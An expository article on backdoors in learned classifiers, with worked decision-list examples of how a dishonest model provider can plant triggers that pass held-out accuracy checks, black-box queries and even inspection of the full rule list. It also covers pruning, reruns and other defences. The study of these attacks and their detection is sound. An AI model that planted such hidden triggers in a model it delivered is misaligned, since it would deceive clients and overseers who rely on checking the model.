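# Undetectable backdoors in learned classifiers and the role of the hypothesis class

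## What is a backdoor on inputs that never occur?

A classifier is a program, now usually built by machine learning, that takes an input such as an image or a loan application and returns a label. A backdoor is a deliberate, hidden change to a classifier. The altered classifier returns the same labels as the original on nearly all inputs, but it returns the label the attacker wants on inputs that carry a trigger, a feature the attacker picked in advance. The threat exists mainly because most organisations rely on models that someone else trained. Training takes hardware and expertise, so they pay a provider or download a finished model.

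Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg gave an early demonstration in *BadNets* (2017). One of their networks read handwritten digits well unless a small mark appeared in the corner of the image. Another mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs when the sign carried a particular sticker, and its accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 1%. For several years, researchers developed new attacks and defences without proofs, and formal definitions came later. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, defined the problem for an attacker who adds mislabelled examples to the training data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, defined what it means for a dishonest trainer to hide a backdoor from everyone who lacks a secret key. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*,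 considered a defender who must judge a single input when it arrives. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, describe backdoors for one family of networks. These backdoors barely change the probability distribution of the final weights, so even unlimited computing power would hardly help someone detect them from the weights.

### The client's check

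Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the problem with a bank that pays a provider, "Snoogle", to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank keeps some past applications to itself and counts the classifier's mistakes on them. Gu and colleagues describe a similar check, in which the user sends the provider the design of a network, receives the weights, and accepts them if accuracy reaches a target on held-out data that the provider never sees. The target may come from a service contract or from the accuracy of a simpler model that the user trained in-house.

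This is a good way to measure average error, but only average error. Snoogle could build in a rule that approves any application whose requested amount ends in certain digits, then sell customers a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them which digits to use.

Explaining exactly why the check fails requires some terms from learning theory. The data distribution, D, is the probability distribution from which ordinary inputs come and on which error is measured. For the bank, it describes the applications that customers actually send. The support of D is the set of inputs that can occur, which on a finite domain means those with positive probability. Suppose that customers always ask for whole dollars, although the software would accept cents. Then the support can include a request for $12,000 but not one for $12,000.37. A zero-probability region is a non-empty set of inputs to which D gives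 probability exactly zero, such as the set of all requests ending in 37 cents.

The hypothesis class is the set of functions from which the learner must choose its classifier. A bank that wants a simple rule might insist on income thresholds, which approve everyone at or above some cut-off and refuse everyone below it. The VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) measures how flexible a class is by the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. For income thresholds it equals 1, because for any one applicant there is a cut-off that approves them and another that refuses them, but no cut-off approves the poorer of two applicants while refusing the richer.

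Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing a function in the class with the fewest errors on the training set. If the bank's decisions really do follow a threshold, setting the cut-off at the lowest approved income in the records is ERM, since it makes no errors there. Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning means using random labelled examples to find a hypothesis whose error under D is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. In the threshold example, 300 past decisions are enough for an error of at most 1% with 95% probability, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. Richer classes need more examples, roughly in proportion to their VC dimension. But however many examples there are, the guarantee covers only error under D, so a hypothesis can satisfy it and still give absurd answers to requests for $12,000.37.

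### The construction when any function will do

Let h be the clean classifier, the one honest training would have produced. Let A be a zero-probability region, and let t be the target label, the one the attacker wants on triggered inputs. The attacker delivers a classifier h′ with h′(x) = t for every x in A and h′(x) = h(x) everywhere else.

The errors of h and h′ can differ only because of inputs on which the two functions disagree, and all of those lie in A. Hence

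|err(h′) − err(h)| ≤ Pr[h′(x) ≠ h(x)] ≤ D(A) = 0,

where err and Pr both refer to inputs drawn from D. The measured error on held-out data is also the same, with probability 1.

No other test on the samples can distinguish h′ from h either. With probability 1, none of the m inputs drawn from D lies in A, so the list of inputs and labels has exactly the same distribution whether the labels come from h or h′. Any test the bank runs on that list therefore returns each verdict with the same probability in both cases, no matter how much computation it uses or how large m is.

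The attacker still needs a way to move real inputs into A. Manoj and Blum call a map a patch function if it adds a trigger to an input without changing the input's true label. In their example, the attacker adds an invisible pixel or a special character to a spam email, which any reader would still recognise as spam. In the bank example, the patch function adds 37 cents to the requested amount. This doesn't affect whether the applicant can repay, but it moves any application from the region where h determines the decision into A, where the attacker chooses it.

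The argument so far assumes that the attacker may return any function, which clients seldom allow. Gu and colleagues point out that the easiest backdoor would add a second network alongside the honest one to detect the trigger and override the output. Their attacker cannot do this because the user has fixed the architecture, so he has to find weights that make the prescribed network do both jobs. Gu and colleagues found such weights by training on poisoned data, so a large neural network evidently has room for the extra behaviour. The class of income thresholds cannot express h′, because h′ depends on the cents and no income cut-off does.

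If h′ must belong to a restricted class, the restriction does not limit the attacker for some classes, while for others it rules out this kind of backdoor. Manoj and Blum measure this difference by what they call memorization capacity, the number of disjoint regions whose labels the attacker can set freely while leaving the classifier unchanged with probability 1 under D.

### How rare is "never"?

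The strictest reading of "never occur" is that the inputs have probability exactly zero, and memorization capacity relies on this reading. On a continuous domain, a region with probability zero can still lie inside the support of the distribution. For example, under the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, every single point has probability zero, but the support is the whole interval.

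Cryptographers usually ask for negligible probability instead, meaning that for every polynomial p, the probability is below 1/p(n) once the size parameter n is large enough. The standard example is 2⁻ⁿ, which the simplest construction of Goldwasser and colleagues achieves. It splits the input's coordinates into n groups and compares the parity of the signs in each group with one bit of a secret random string. If all n bits match, the backdoor activates. Any fixed input matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ over the choice of the string, but an attacker who knows the string can make any input match by flipping the signs of at most n coordinates. Random testing could now find a trigger, but with n = 100, a client who tried 10¹⁸ inputs without knowing the string would have less than one chance in a trillion.

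Christiano and colleagues let the backdoored function disagree with the original on inputs that can occur, as long as the total probability of those inputs is at most a small tolerance ε. If that probability is exactly ε, about 1/ε random inputs have a good chance of including a disagreement. The trigger is itself a random draw from D, so it looks as ordinary as any other input, and only the function's behaviour on it is wrong. A request ending in 37 cents, by contrast, looks odd to anyone who knows that customers ask for whole dollars.

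These differences determine which theorems apply. In the income-threshold example, suppose incomes are spread evenly over a continuous range. Moving the cut-off within that range changes the decision for an interval of incomes with positive probability. An attacker who may only change decisions on a set of inputs with probability zero therefore cannot move it, but one allowed a probability of up to ε can move it slightly and flip the decision for everyone between the old and new cut-offs. A proof that a class has no room for backdoors in the exact sense therefore does not carry over to the approximate sense.

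### Four inspectors

The bank in the example only draws samples from D. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a formal counterpart, an observer who sees only the classifier's averages over D, such as its expected loss. The attacker can evade this observer as long as the backdoor is rare under D.

An inspector who chooses her own queries is in a much better position. She can enter $12,000.37 even if no customer ever would, and she can try all hundred possible endings, so the trigger's zero probability under D doesn't protect the attacker. The attacker is protected instead by the number of possible triggers. If the trigger were a secret 100-bit string, she would have about 10³⁰ candidates to check. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if she cannot distinguish the backdoored classifier from a clean one.

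Someone who can also read the model's full description is a white-box inspector. Here "black-box" and "white-box" describe the inspector's access, though much of the older literature uses them for the attacker's. A white-box inspector would notice a plainly written rule such as "if the cents are 37, approve", and Goldwasser and colleagues concede that she could also detect their parity construction from the structure of the network. Hiding a backdoor from her takes cryptography or something close to it.

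Finally, an inspector may monitor the classifier while it runs and see the input that carries the trigger. She has the model and one input, and only has to decide whether the model's answer on that input is trustworthy. Christiano and colleagues chose this case because the 2022 constructions make it hopeless, for some models, to flag a backdoor without an input. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction between model detection and sample detection in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. Having the input seems to put the inspector in her best position, though an attacker can still defeat her if the hypothesis class is rich enough.

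### Detection needs something to compare with

Suppose the bank's inspector queries $12,000.37, and the classifier approves a loan that it refuses at $12,000. She cannot tell from the past applications whether she has found a backdoor, because they contain no information about what should happen at 37 cents. The functions h and h′ fit every past application equally well, and h could equally be described as the tampered version of h′. Christiano and colleagues note that this symmetry makes defence impossible unless some rule of the game breaks it. In their game, the trigger is chosen at random after the attacker has committed to the original function.

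One answer is to assume that inputs outside the support also have true labels. Manoj and Blum assume that a true labeller in the hypothesis class assigns a correct answer to every input in the domain, including those that never occur. A backdoor is then a planted error relative to that labeller. This definition matches the ordinary sense of harm, but the inspector generally has no access to the labeller's answers, which is why she needed a learned classifier.

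Goldwasser and colleagues instead compare the attacker's procedure with honest training. Training involves random choices, so each procedure yields a distribution over classifiers. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test separates the two distributions with more than negligible advantage. This definition doesn't require specifying the right answer at 37 cents, which an honestly trained model might well get wrong. But "backdoored" then no longer describes a single function. If honest training sometimes produces exactly the h′ that the attacker delivered, no one can tell from h′ alone which procedure produced it.

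The honest distribution can also be unknown. A model downloaded from a public repository is one fixed set of weights, and nobody knows the distribution of clean weights it might have come from. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) construct such a distribution by adding random Gaussian noise to some of the pretrained weights. They argue that, under a condition on how confidently the model separates its labels, every noisy copy classifies exactly as the original does. Their undetectability proof is relative to this constructed distribution, so what it establishes about real downloads depends on whether the noisy copies are the right comparison.

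Pichler and colleagues study how much reference information a detector needs to identify attacks that poison the training data. They give the detector progressively more information: the trained model with some clean samples, then the training set, then the complete clean distribution, and finally the distribution of the poisoned examples too. With both distributions, detection is a standard hypothesis test. The limits apply to detectors that are meant to work against every attack and have no information about the one used. If infinitely many different examples are possible, then for any such detector some combination of clean data and attack makes it no better than guessing, even when it has the complete clean distribution. If the number of possible examples is finite, any fixed error rate better than guessing requires a training set that grows at least in proportion to the square root of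 that number. There are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, and the square root of that number has more than 900 digits.

That lower bound no longer holds when clean and poisoned examples never overlap. Somebody who holds the training set and knows D can then look for an example that cannot occur under D. A request ending in 37 cents would be easy to spot in the bank's training records, but Snoogle kept those records and gave the bank only the finished classifier.

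Pichler and colleagues say that detection can still work against particular, known kinds of attack. They also observe that almost all published work on defences reports results only for backdoored models, with no false-alarm rate for clean ones. A detector that flagged every model would do very well on such a test.

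## How does a backdoor fit into a decision list?

A bank that distrusts elaborate models might ask Snoogle for a classifier its own staff can read, such as a decision list, which is an ordered list of if-then rules. *Learning Decision Lists* (Rivest, 1987) introduced this class and gave a simple algorithm that learns it. Decision lists are small enough that anyone can check by hand whether a backdoor fits into one.

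### Rules, exceptions and a default

Suppose that an input consists of n yes-or-no features x₁, …, xₙ, each equal to 1 or 0. A literal is a condition on one feature, such as "x₁ = 1" or "x₃ = 0". A term joins literals with "and". A decision list is a sequence of pairs

(f₁, v₁), (f₂, v₂), …, (fᵣ, vᵣ),

where each fⱼ is a term, each vⱼ is a label (0 or 1), and the last term is the constant "true". The output on an input x is vⱼ for the smallest j such that x satisfies fⱼ. In other words, the first rule that applies decides the label, and the last pair is a default for everything else. In a k-decision list, no term has more than k literals, but the list may have any number of rules.

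Rivest describes a decision list as a general pattern with exceptions, with the exceptions listed first. A bank's list might be "if the applicant has defaulted before, refuse; otherwise, if their income reaches the threshold, approve; otherwise, refuse."

Larger values of k give a more expressive class. Rivest proved that k-decision lists include every decision tree of depth k, every k-DNF formula (terms of at most k literals joined by "or"), and every k-CNF formula ("or"-clauses of at most k literals joined by "and"). He also proved that the lists can express some functions that no k-DNF or k-CNF formula can. Kohavi and Benson (1993), in *Research Note on Decision Lists*, found a false claim in that last proof, but the result still holds because they derived it from a stronger theorem.

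1-decision lists are much weaker. According to *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms*, they are all linear threshold functions, which give every feature a weight and output 1 when the weighted sum reaches some threshold. Still, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) points out that an algorithm for learning 1-decision lists can also learn k-decision lists, by adding a new feature for each term of up to k literals and then learning a 1-decision list over the new features.

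### The greedy algorithm

Rivest's algorithm builds the list from the top:

1. If no training examples are left, stop.
2. Find a term such that all the remaining examples that satisfy it have the same label. If there is no such term, report that no k-decision list fits the data.
3. Add a rule with that term and that label to the end of the list.
4. Remove the examples that satisfy the term, and go back to step 1.

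The algorithm never has to undo a choice. If some k-decision list L fits all the data, it also fits the examples that remain at any stage. The first rule in L that applies to any remaining example decides all the remaining examples that satisfy its term, because no earlier rule applies to them. Those examples must therefore share the rule's label, so step 2 always succeeds when such a list exists. For fixed k there are only about nᵏ terms to try, so the running time is polynomial.

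The guarantee on new data comes from a counting argument that Rivest takes from Blumer and colleagues. A function with error above ε fits m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, so the chance that at least one such function in a class F fits them all is at most |F|(1 − ε)ᵐ. With ten features and k = 1, there are 21 terms, counting "true". Each term can be absent, paired with 0 or paired with 1, and the terms can appear in any order, so there are at most 3²¹ · 21! lists, or about 5 × 10²⁹. About 7,300 examples are then enough for an error of at most 1% with 99% confidence.

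This guarantee holds for every list that fits the examples, including a malicious one that Snoogle wrote without using the algorithm.

Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, calls a learner "proper" if its output always belongs to the class it is learning. Rivest's learner is proper. In the examples below, the client also insists on an output from the class, so Snoogle must deliver a decision list of the agreed kind.

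### A feature that is always zero

Readers can check the worked examples below against Rivest's definitions. Let x₁ = 1 if the applicant's income reaches the threshold, x₂ = 1 if the applicant has repaid an earlier loan, and x₃ = 1 if the requested amount includes cents. All four combinations of x₁ and x₂ occur in the data, but applicants always ask for whole dollars, so x₃ is always 0 there.

Let L be the honest list. Snoogle puts one rule in front of it:

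if x₃ = 1, approve.

The new test has one literal, so the result is still a k-decision list for any k ≥ 1. L still decides every application for whole dollars, and the error under D does not change, but every application with cents is now approved. The new rule must come first. If Snoogle placed it just above the default, it would approve only applicants whom no earlier rule had refused.

Suppose the bank allows only one rule, which tests a single literal, plus a default. The class then has eight functions: the two constants, the three features and their three negations. Let the honest classifier be x₁, which approves exactly the applicants whose income is high enough. The two constants, x₂ and "not x₂" each disagree with x₁ on two of the four ordinary inputs. So do x₃ and "not x₃", because they are constant on whole-dollar requests. "Not x₁" disagrees on all four. Only x₁ matches the honest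 classifier on every ordinary input, so the class contains no backdoored version of it.

That result depends on the one-literal limit and on the honest classifier. If the bank allows two literals in its one test, Snoogle can write "if x₁ = 0 and x₃ = 0, refuse; otherwise approve". This agrees with x₁ on whole-dollar requests and approves everything with cents. If the honest classifier refuses everyone, one literal is enough, because "if x₃ = 1, approve; otherwise refuse" gives the same answers on ordinary data. Whether there is room for a backdoor thus depends on the hypothesis class, the data distribution and the honest classifier, which is why Manoj and Blum define memorization capacity in terms of all three.

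### Two boxes that nobody ticks together

An input can be missing from the data even when no single feature is constant. Suppose a bank's form has two boxes, "student" (x₁) and "retired" (x₂), and the bank uses a 1-decision list to decide whether to waive a fee (label 1) or charge it (label 0). Nobody ticks both boxes, so the input x₁x₂ = 11 has probability zero. Let D be uniform on the other three inputs, 00, 01 and 10.

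If the bank charges everyone, all three labels are 0. "Always charge" fits the data, but so does AND, which waives the fee only when both boxes are ticked:

if x₁ = 0, charge; if x₂ = 0, charge; otherwise waive.

Snoogle can deliver this list and privately tell its friends to tick both boxes.

Now suppose the bank waives the fee for students and for retired people. The labels at 00, 01 and 10 are 0, 1 and 1, which are the labels of OR. To plant a backdoor, Snoogle would have to change the label at 11 from 1 to 0. The resulting function is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one box is ticked. No 1-decision list computes XOR. Because XOR isn't constant, the first rule of such a list would have to test one literal and give the same label to both inputs that satisfy it. But each of the four literals holds on one input that XOR labels 0 and one that it labels 1. For example, x₁ = 1 holds on 10, which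 has label 1, and on 11, which has label 0.

The threshold form of 1-decision lists leads to the same conclusion. If the weights are w₁ and w₂ and the threshold is θ, the labels of OR require 0 < θ, w₁ ≥ θ and w₂ ≥ θ. Then w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ > θ, so the label at 11 must be 1.

1-decision lists can compute all sixteen Boolean functions of two features except XOR and its negation. There are eight ways to label 00, 01 and 10. In six of them, the attacker can choose either label for 11. In the other two, which are the labels of OR and of its negation, the class allows only one label for 11. So if we know that a classifier belongs to a small enough class, its behavior on ordinary data can determine what it does on inputs that never occur.

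This protects the bank from Snoogle's choice, but the classifier may still make errors. If the bank would want to charge someone who claims to be both a student and retired, every 1-decision list that is right about ordinary customers will be wrong about that person. Manoj and Blum rule out this case by assuming that the true labeller belongs to the class.

A 2-decision list needs only one extra rule to compute XOR:

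if x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, charge; if x₁ = 1, waive; if x₂ = 1, waive; otherwise charge.

This is the cents example in a different form, because "x₁ and x₂", treated as a single feature, is always zero in the data. In general, if the list can be any length, any term of at most k literals that no ordinary input satisfies can be the first rule of a backdoored k-decision list. Such a term isn't strictly necessary, since the 1-decision list for AND isolated 11 by excluding the other inputs one rule at a time.

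### Querying a list and reading it

Samples from D reveal none of these backdoors, but an inspector who chooses her own queries would quickly find them all, since two or three features allow only four or eight possible inputs. Snoogle needs more features to hide a backdoor from her.

Let s be a secret string of n bits that no customer ever enters. The function that is 1 at s and 0 everywhere else is a conjunction of n literals, and it is also a 1-decision list:

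if x₁ ≠ s₁, output 0; …; if xₙ ≠ sₙ, output 0; otherwise output 1.

Suppose Snoogle picks s uniformly at random and the honest classifier is "always 0". Until the inspector tries s, every answer is 0, and she learns only that s is not the string she just tried. After q different queries, she has found it with probability q/2ⁿ. With n = 100 and a trillion queries, that is less than one in 10¹⁸. If Snoogle has to avoid strings that customers use, the probability rises, but hardly at all if those strings are a tiny share of the total.

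Angluin (1988) proved the matching worst-case result in *Queries and Concept Learning*. She imagined an adversary who answers "no" to each query and crosses that string off a list of candidates. Since each query removes at most one candidate, an algorithm that must identify the hidden string with certainty needs 2ⁿ − 1 queries. Angluin also considered the more powerful superset query, in which the learner proposes a set and asks whether it contains every input that the unknown function labels 1. If it doesn't, the answer includes an input that the set misses. One such query is enough to reveal the hidden string.

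A backdoor that works for only one complete input isn't much use, because every customer would have to submit the same application. It is more practical to make the backdoor depend on a single field. Suppose the form has a 100-bit reference field that the honest list ignores, and that the honest list ends with "otherwise refuse". Snoogle replaces this ending with a hundred rules of the form "if bit i of the reference differs from sᵢ, refuse", followed by "otherwise approve". Each test still has one literal. Applicants whom the honest list would have refused by default can now get a loan by entering s in the reference field, but those refused by an earlier rule are still refused. An inspector who knows the honest list and needs only s still succeeds with probability about q/2¹⁰⁰.

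An inspector can find this backdoor by reading the list, since the hundred rules reveal s. More generally, the logic of a 1-decision list can't conceal anything. An input reaches a rule only if every earlier test fails, and each failed test fixes the value of one feature. The inspector can therefore describe every input that the rule decides by writing down those values and checking that they don't contradict each other.

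When each test has two literals, a failed test means that at least one of them is false. Finding an input that meets a collection of such conditions is the 2-SAT problem, which has fast algorithms. With three literals per test, the problem becomes 3-SAT, for which no fast algorithm is known.

### When reading is hard

The problem 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of 0s and 1s satisfies a collection of clauses, each of which joins three literals with "or". It is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would imply P = NP. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, showed how to turn any collection of clauses into a decision list. They write one rule per clause, which outputs 0 whenever the clause is false. The clause "x₁ = 1 or x₂ = 0 or x₃ = 1", for example, becomes

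if x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0, output 0.

The default outputs 1. An input reaches the default exactly when it makes every clause true, so deciding whether any input reaches it means solving the original problem. If each clause has three literals, the result is a 3-decision list. An inspector could therefore have the complete list, understand every line, and still be unable to tell whether any input reaches the default.

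Ignatiev and Marques-Silva contrast this with decision trees, where the same question is easy because each path from the root to a leaf describes the inputs that reach that leaf. The question becomes hard again when a model adds up the outputs of many trees. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) proves, also by reduction from 3-SAT, that finding an input with a given output is NP-complete for such ensembles. Huang and Zhao plant backdoors in tree ensembles in polynomial time, but their method for extracting them relies on a solver for an NP problem. They conclude that their results suggest a gap in complexity between attack and defence. The results don't prove one, because reducing extraction to a hard problem shows that a solver for that problem is sufficient but doesn't rule out a faster method.

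NP-completeness is not enough to hide a backdoor cryptographically. It means that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm solves every instance, but Snoogle needs a way to produce particular instances that nearly always defeat the inspector. Servedio distinguishes worst-case hardness assumptions, such as P ≠ NP, from the stronger average-case assumptions that people sometimes call cryptographic. Snoogle also has to know a trigger, because a list whose default even Snoogle can't reach is useless to its customers. So Snoogle must generate a list together with an input that reaches the default, while ensuring that nobody else can find such an input from the list. Nobody knows how to do this assuming only that P ≠ NP.

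An experiment on real lists also suggests that an inspector could analyse them in practice. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva trained 360 decision lists on data from 72 datasets, with between 6 and 2,055 rules each. They then used a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, to find all the explanations for the lists' decisions. Each explanation was a minimal set of feature values that guarantee a decision or that, if changed, could change it. The solver finished every list within the half-hour limit on a laptop, even though some of the formulas had almost four million clauses. However, the lists came from an ordinary learning program, so the experiment doesn't show how well a solver would handle a list designed to be difficult.

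Finally, an inspector may be able to detect a backdoor without finding the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues require a backdoored model to be indistinguishable from the output of honest training. A list of hundreds of odd three-literal rules that all output 0, followed by a default of 1, would probably fail that requirement on quick inspection. The inspector can check whether Rivest's algorithm could have produced such a list.

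### What an honest run could have produced

An inspector who also has the training examples can run them through the list and count how many each rule decides. In the cents example, the rule "if x₃ = 1, approve" decides none of them, which looks like proof of tampering because the greedy algorithm adds rules to account for examples.

Rivest's step 2 doesn't strictly require a new rule to cover any of the remaining examples, because a term that none of them satisfies meets the step's condition trivially. But choosing such a term removes no examples, so an algorithm that tries terms in a fixed order would keep choosing it forever. Any sensible version of the algorithm must therefore require each new rule to cover at least one remaining example. With that requirement, a rule with a count of zero does show that somebody departed from the algorithm.

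The default is harder to judge. Rivest's algorithm stops when no examples remain, without setting a default, although his definition of a decision list requires one. A Lisp program titled *decision list learning algorithm (Rivest)* always uses 0 as the default, but this is only a convention. If the inspector treats an unused default as suspicious, she will flag many lists that have no backdoor.

This freedom is enough to produce the AND backdoor. The examples are 00, 01 and 10, all with label 0. An honest run may start with the term "x₁ = 0", which covers 00 and 01, and continue with "x₂ = 0", which covers 10 and leaves no examples. With a default of 0, the list means "always charge", and with a default of 1, it is AND. Both runs follow the algorithm exactly, as does a run that picks the term "true" first and finishes in one step.

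Snoogle doesn't even need an unused default. Suppose the bank waives the fee for retired people and charges everyone else, so that the labels at 00, 01 and 10 are 0, 1 and 0. The greedy algorithm can produce either of these lists:

- if x₂ = 1, waive; otherwise charge.
- if x₁ = 1, charge; if x₂ = 1, waive; otherwise charge.

Every line in both lists decides some of the training examples. The lists differ only on input 11, where one waives the fee and the other charges it. If the bank's actual policy is to charge all students, the shorter list has a backdoor that any student can use by also ticking "retired". Snoogle planted it just by choosing which term to try first. Nothing in the list or the training data contradicts an honest explanation for that choice.

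The bank can remove this freedom by specifying which term to pick when several qualify. Rivest suggests picking the one that covers the most remaining examples. If the three inputs are about equally common in the data, this rule picks "true" in the AND example, and the only possible result is "always charge". In the last example it starts with "if x₂ = 0, charge", but then "true", "x₂ = 1" and "x₁ = 0" tie, because each covers the one remaining input, 01. The first two waive the fee at 11, but "x₁ = 0" leaves 11 to the default, which may charge the fee. The bank therefore also has to fix the default and an order for tied terms. It can then rerun the algorithm on the same data and compare the results line by line. It shouldn't ask for the shortest list that fits, since Rivest notes that finding one is NP-hard in general.

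Reruns are less informative when the honest algorithm makes random choices. *Privately Learning Decision Lists and a Differentially Private Winnow* (2026) describes a greedy learner for k-decision lists that picks rules at random, favoring better ones, so that no single training example has much influence on the output. If such a learner has a fair chance of adding a rule that only one example supports, it must have nearly the same chance of adding that rule when the example is missing. A rule that covers no training examples would therefore not prove tampering.

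### Pruning the rules that never apply

The bank can delete an unused rule without having Snoogle's training data or knowing who wrote the rule or why. Suppose the bank has m clean samples from D that Snoogle has never seen. It runs them through the list and deletes any rule that decides none of them, even if that rule is the default. It then removes the test from the last remaining rule, which becomes the default.

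Deletion changes the output only on inputs that a deleted rule used to decide. A rule that decides more than a fraction η of ordinary inputs goes unused on m samples with probability at most (1 − η)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−ηm). If the list has r rules, the probability that this happens to any of them is at most r·e^(−ηm). Setting this equal to δ gives

η = ln(r/δ)/m.

For 20 rules, 10,000 samples and 99% confidence, η is ln(2,000)/10,000, or about 0.076%. Even if the bank deleted twenty rules that each decided that share of ordinary inputs, the classifier's output would change on at most about 1.5% of those inputs.

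The counting argument Rivest used for learning gives a better estimate. Deleting rules from a 20-rule list can produce at most 2²⁰ different lists. The bank's final list agrees with the delivered list on all m samples. The probability that any of these lists does so while differing from the delivered list on more than a fraction ε of ordinary inputs is at most 2²⁰(1 − ε)ᵐ. For the same numbers, this limits the total change to just under 0.19%.

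Pruning removes the cents rule, the default in the AND list and the final approval in the list with the secret reference code. It also removes the default in the list built from 3-SAT, because the bank can delete it without knowing whether any input reaches it. However, pruning doesn't change either fee-waiver list for retired people, since ordinary customers use every line. It also doesn't change the two-literal list from earlier, "if x₁ = 0 and x₃ = 0, refuse; otherwise approve", because the backdoor is part of a rule that ordinary applicants need.

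The main objection to pruning is that it also removes rare but legitimate exceptions. Suppose a rule protects a kind of applicant who appears once in 50,000 applications. The chance that no such applicant appears among 10,000 samples is about 82%, so the bank will probably delete the rule. Average error barely changes, but the list now mistreats every applicant the rule was meant to protect. Decision lists are particularly vulnerable to this problem because they put exceptions in separate rules.

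Many small exceptions can also add up. Manoj and Blum mention a "long tail" theory that atypical examples make up a large share of real data and that a model has to memorise them to do well. The largest list in Ignatiev and Marques-Silva's experiments has 2,055 rules. For a list of that size, even the better of the two estimates allows 10,000 samples to miss rules that together decide about 13% of ordinary inputs.

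The bank would therefore like to keep the honest exceptions and delete only the planted ones, but it can't tell them apart by their counts, because both are zero. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) similarly conclude in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without assumptions about the structure of the data, a backdoor in a poisoned training set is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally. Someone who knows the lending business might see that a rule about bankruptcy has a purpose and a rule about cents doesn't, but Snoogle can choose a trigger that sounds like a sensible exception.

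## Which hypothesis classes leave room for a backdoor?

The bank would not have to judge individual rules if it could ask for a classifier from a class that leaves no room for a backdoor. Manoj and Blum measure this room by memorization capacity, which can be zero for a very large class and positive for a very small one, depending on which inputs the data cover.

### The definition

Start with a hypothesis class H, a classifier h in H, a data distribution D, and a family C of regions, meaning sets of inputs that the attacker is able to reach. For Manoj and Blum, h is the true labeller. The attacker can memorize k regions on top of h if C contains k non-empty, disjoint regions X₁, …, Xₖ with the following property. For every choice of labels b₁, …, bₖ, some function h′ in H satisfies both

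h′(x) = bᵢ for every x in Xᵢ and every i, and

Pr[h′(x) = h(x)] = 1 for x drawn from D.

The memorization capacity mcap(h, H, C) is the largest k for which this is possible. The capacity of the class is the largest value of mcap(h, H, C) over all h in H, when C contains every non-empty set to which D assigns a probability.

The same regions have to work for all 2ᵏ combinations of labels. If the capacity is 2, an attacker can therefore plant two backdoors at once and choose each target label independently.

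Although the definition doesn't state it, each region must have probability zero. For any region Xᵢ, one function labels it 0 and another labels it 1. Both agree with h with probability 1, so they agree with each other with probability 1. Since they disagree everywhere in Xᵢ, D(Xᵢ) must be 0. In the slides for a 2021 talk, Manoj and Blum state the zero probability as a condition and leave out disjointness. Their definition is equivalent, because overlapping regions could never receive different labels.

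The fee-waiver form from the previous section shows why the definition needs all four ingredients. Nobody ticks both "student" and "retired", and the bank uses a 1-decision list. On top of "always charge", the capacity is 1, because the attacker can choose either label for the input 11. Changing any one ingredient can reduce or increase it:

- If the honest classifier is OR instead, the capacity is 0, because no 1-decision list computes XOR.
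- If the bank also allows tests with two literals, the capacity on top of OR rises to 1.
- If a few ordinary customers do tick both boxes, every input has positive probability and the capacity is 0 for every honest classifier.
- If the website refuses to submit a form with both boxes ticked, the attacker cannot reach 11, and the capacity is again 0.

Enlarging the class or the family of reachable regions never lowers the capacity, and making more inputs possible under D never raises it. No similar rule holds for h, so the bank can't pick the "safest" honest classifier without looking at the rest of the problem.

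In Manoj and Blum's theorems, each available patch function contributes one region to C. That region is the set of inputs produced by applying the patch to every ordinary input whose true label is the opposite of the target label. In their model of data poisoning, an attacker can succeed exactly when the capacity for these regions is at least 1.

### Why VC dimension doesn't settle the question

The capacity of a class H is never larger than its VC dimension. If the attacker can memorize k regions, we can pick one point from each. By definition, for every labelling of these k points, H contains a function that produces it, so the VC dimension of H is at least k.

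This argument uses only some of the functions in H. Let H_h be the set of functions in H that agree with h with probability 1 under D. All the functions in the proof belong to H_h, so the capacity on top of h is at most the VC dimension of H_h. Conversely, if H_h can label some k points in every possible way, each of those points is a region that the attacker can memorize. When the attacker can reach every input, therefore,

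mcap(h, H) = VC(H_h).

A class may be very flexible overall and still contain few functions, or none, that agree with h on ordinary data. The VC dimension of H doesn't depend on D, so we can't use it to tell whether this is the case.

If the domain is finite and every input has positive probability, a function that agrees with h with probability 1 must agree with it on every input. H_h therefore contains only h, and the capacity is 0. This holds for every class, including the class of all functions, whose VC dimension is the number of inputs.

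Manoj's doctoral thesis, *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), gives an example at the other extreme. The class consists of halfspaces through the origin in d dimensions, which output 1 when w·x ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, and has VC dimension d. If D always produces the zero vector, all functions in the class agree on ordinary data because each outputs 1 on that vector. The attacker can set the label of each of the d standard basis vectors separately by making the corresponding weight 1 or −1. The capacity is therefore d, the maximum the bound allows.

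The VC dimension can exceed the capacity even for the class of eight functions from the previous section, which allows a single rule with one literal. The eight functions label the points 100, 010 and 001 in all eight possible ways, so the VC dimension is 3. But when requests never include cents (x₃ = 0), the capacity is only 0 for "approve if x₁ = 1" and 1 for "refuse everyone".

### Counting the room in a decision list

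The cents backdoor has the same form as the first example in Manoj and Blum's slides, where the attacker can memorize the set {x₃ = 1} on top of any decision list.

The argument extends to m features that are always 0. Call them z₁, …, zₘ, and put these rules in front of the honest list:

if z₁ = 1, output b₁; if z₂ = 1, output b₂; …; if zₘ = 1, output bₘ.

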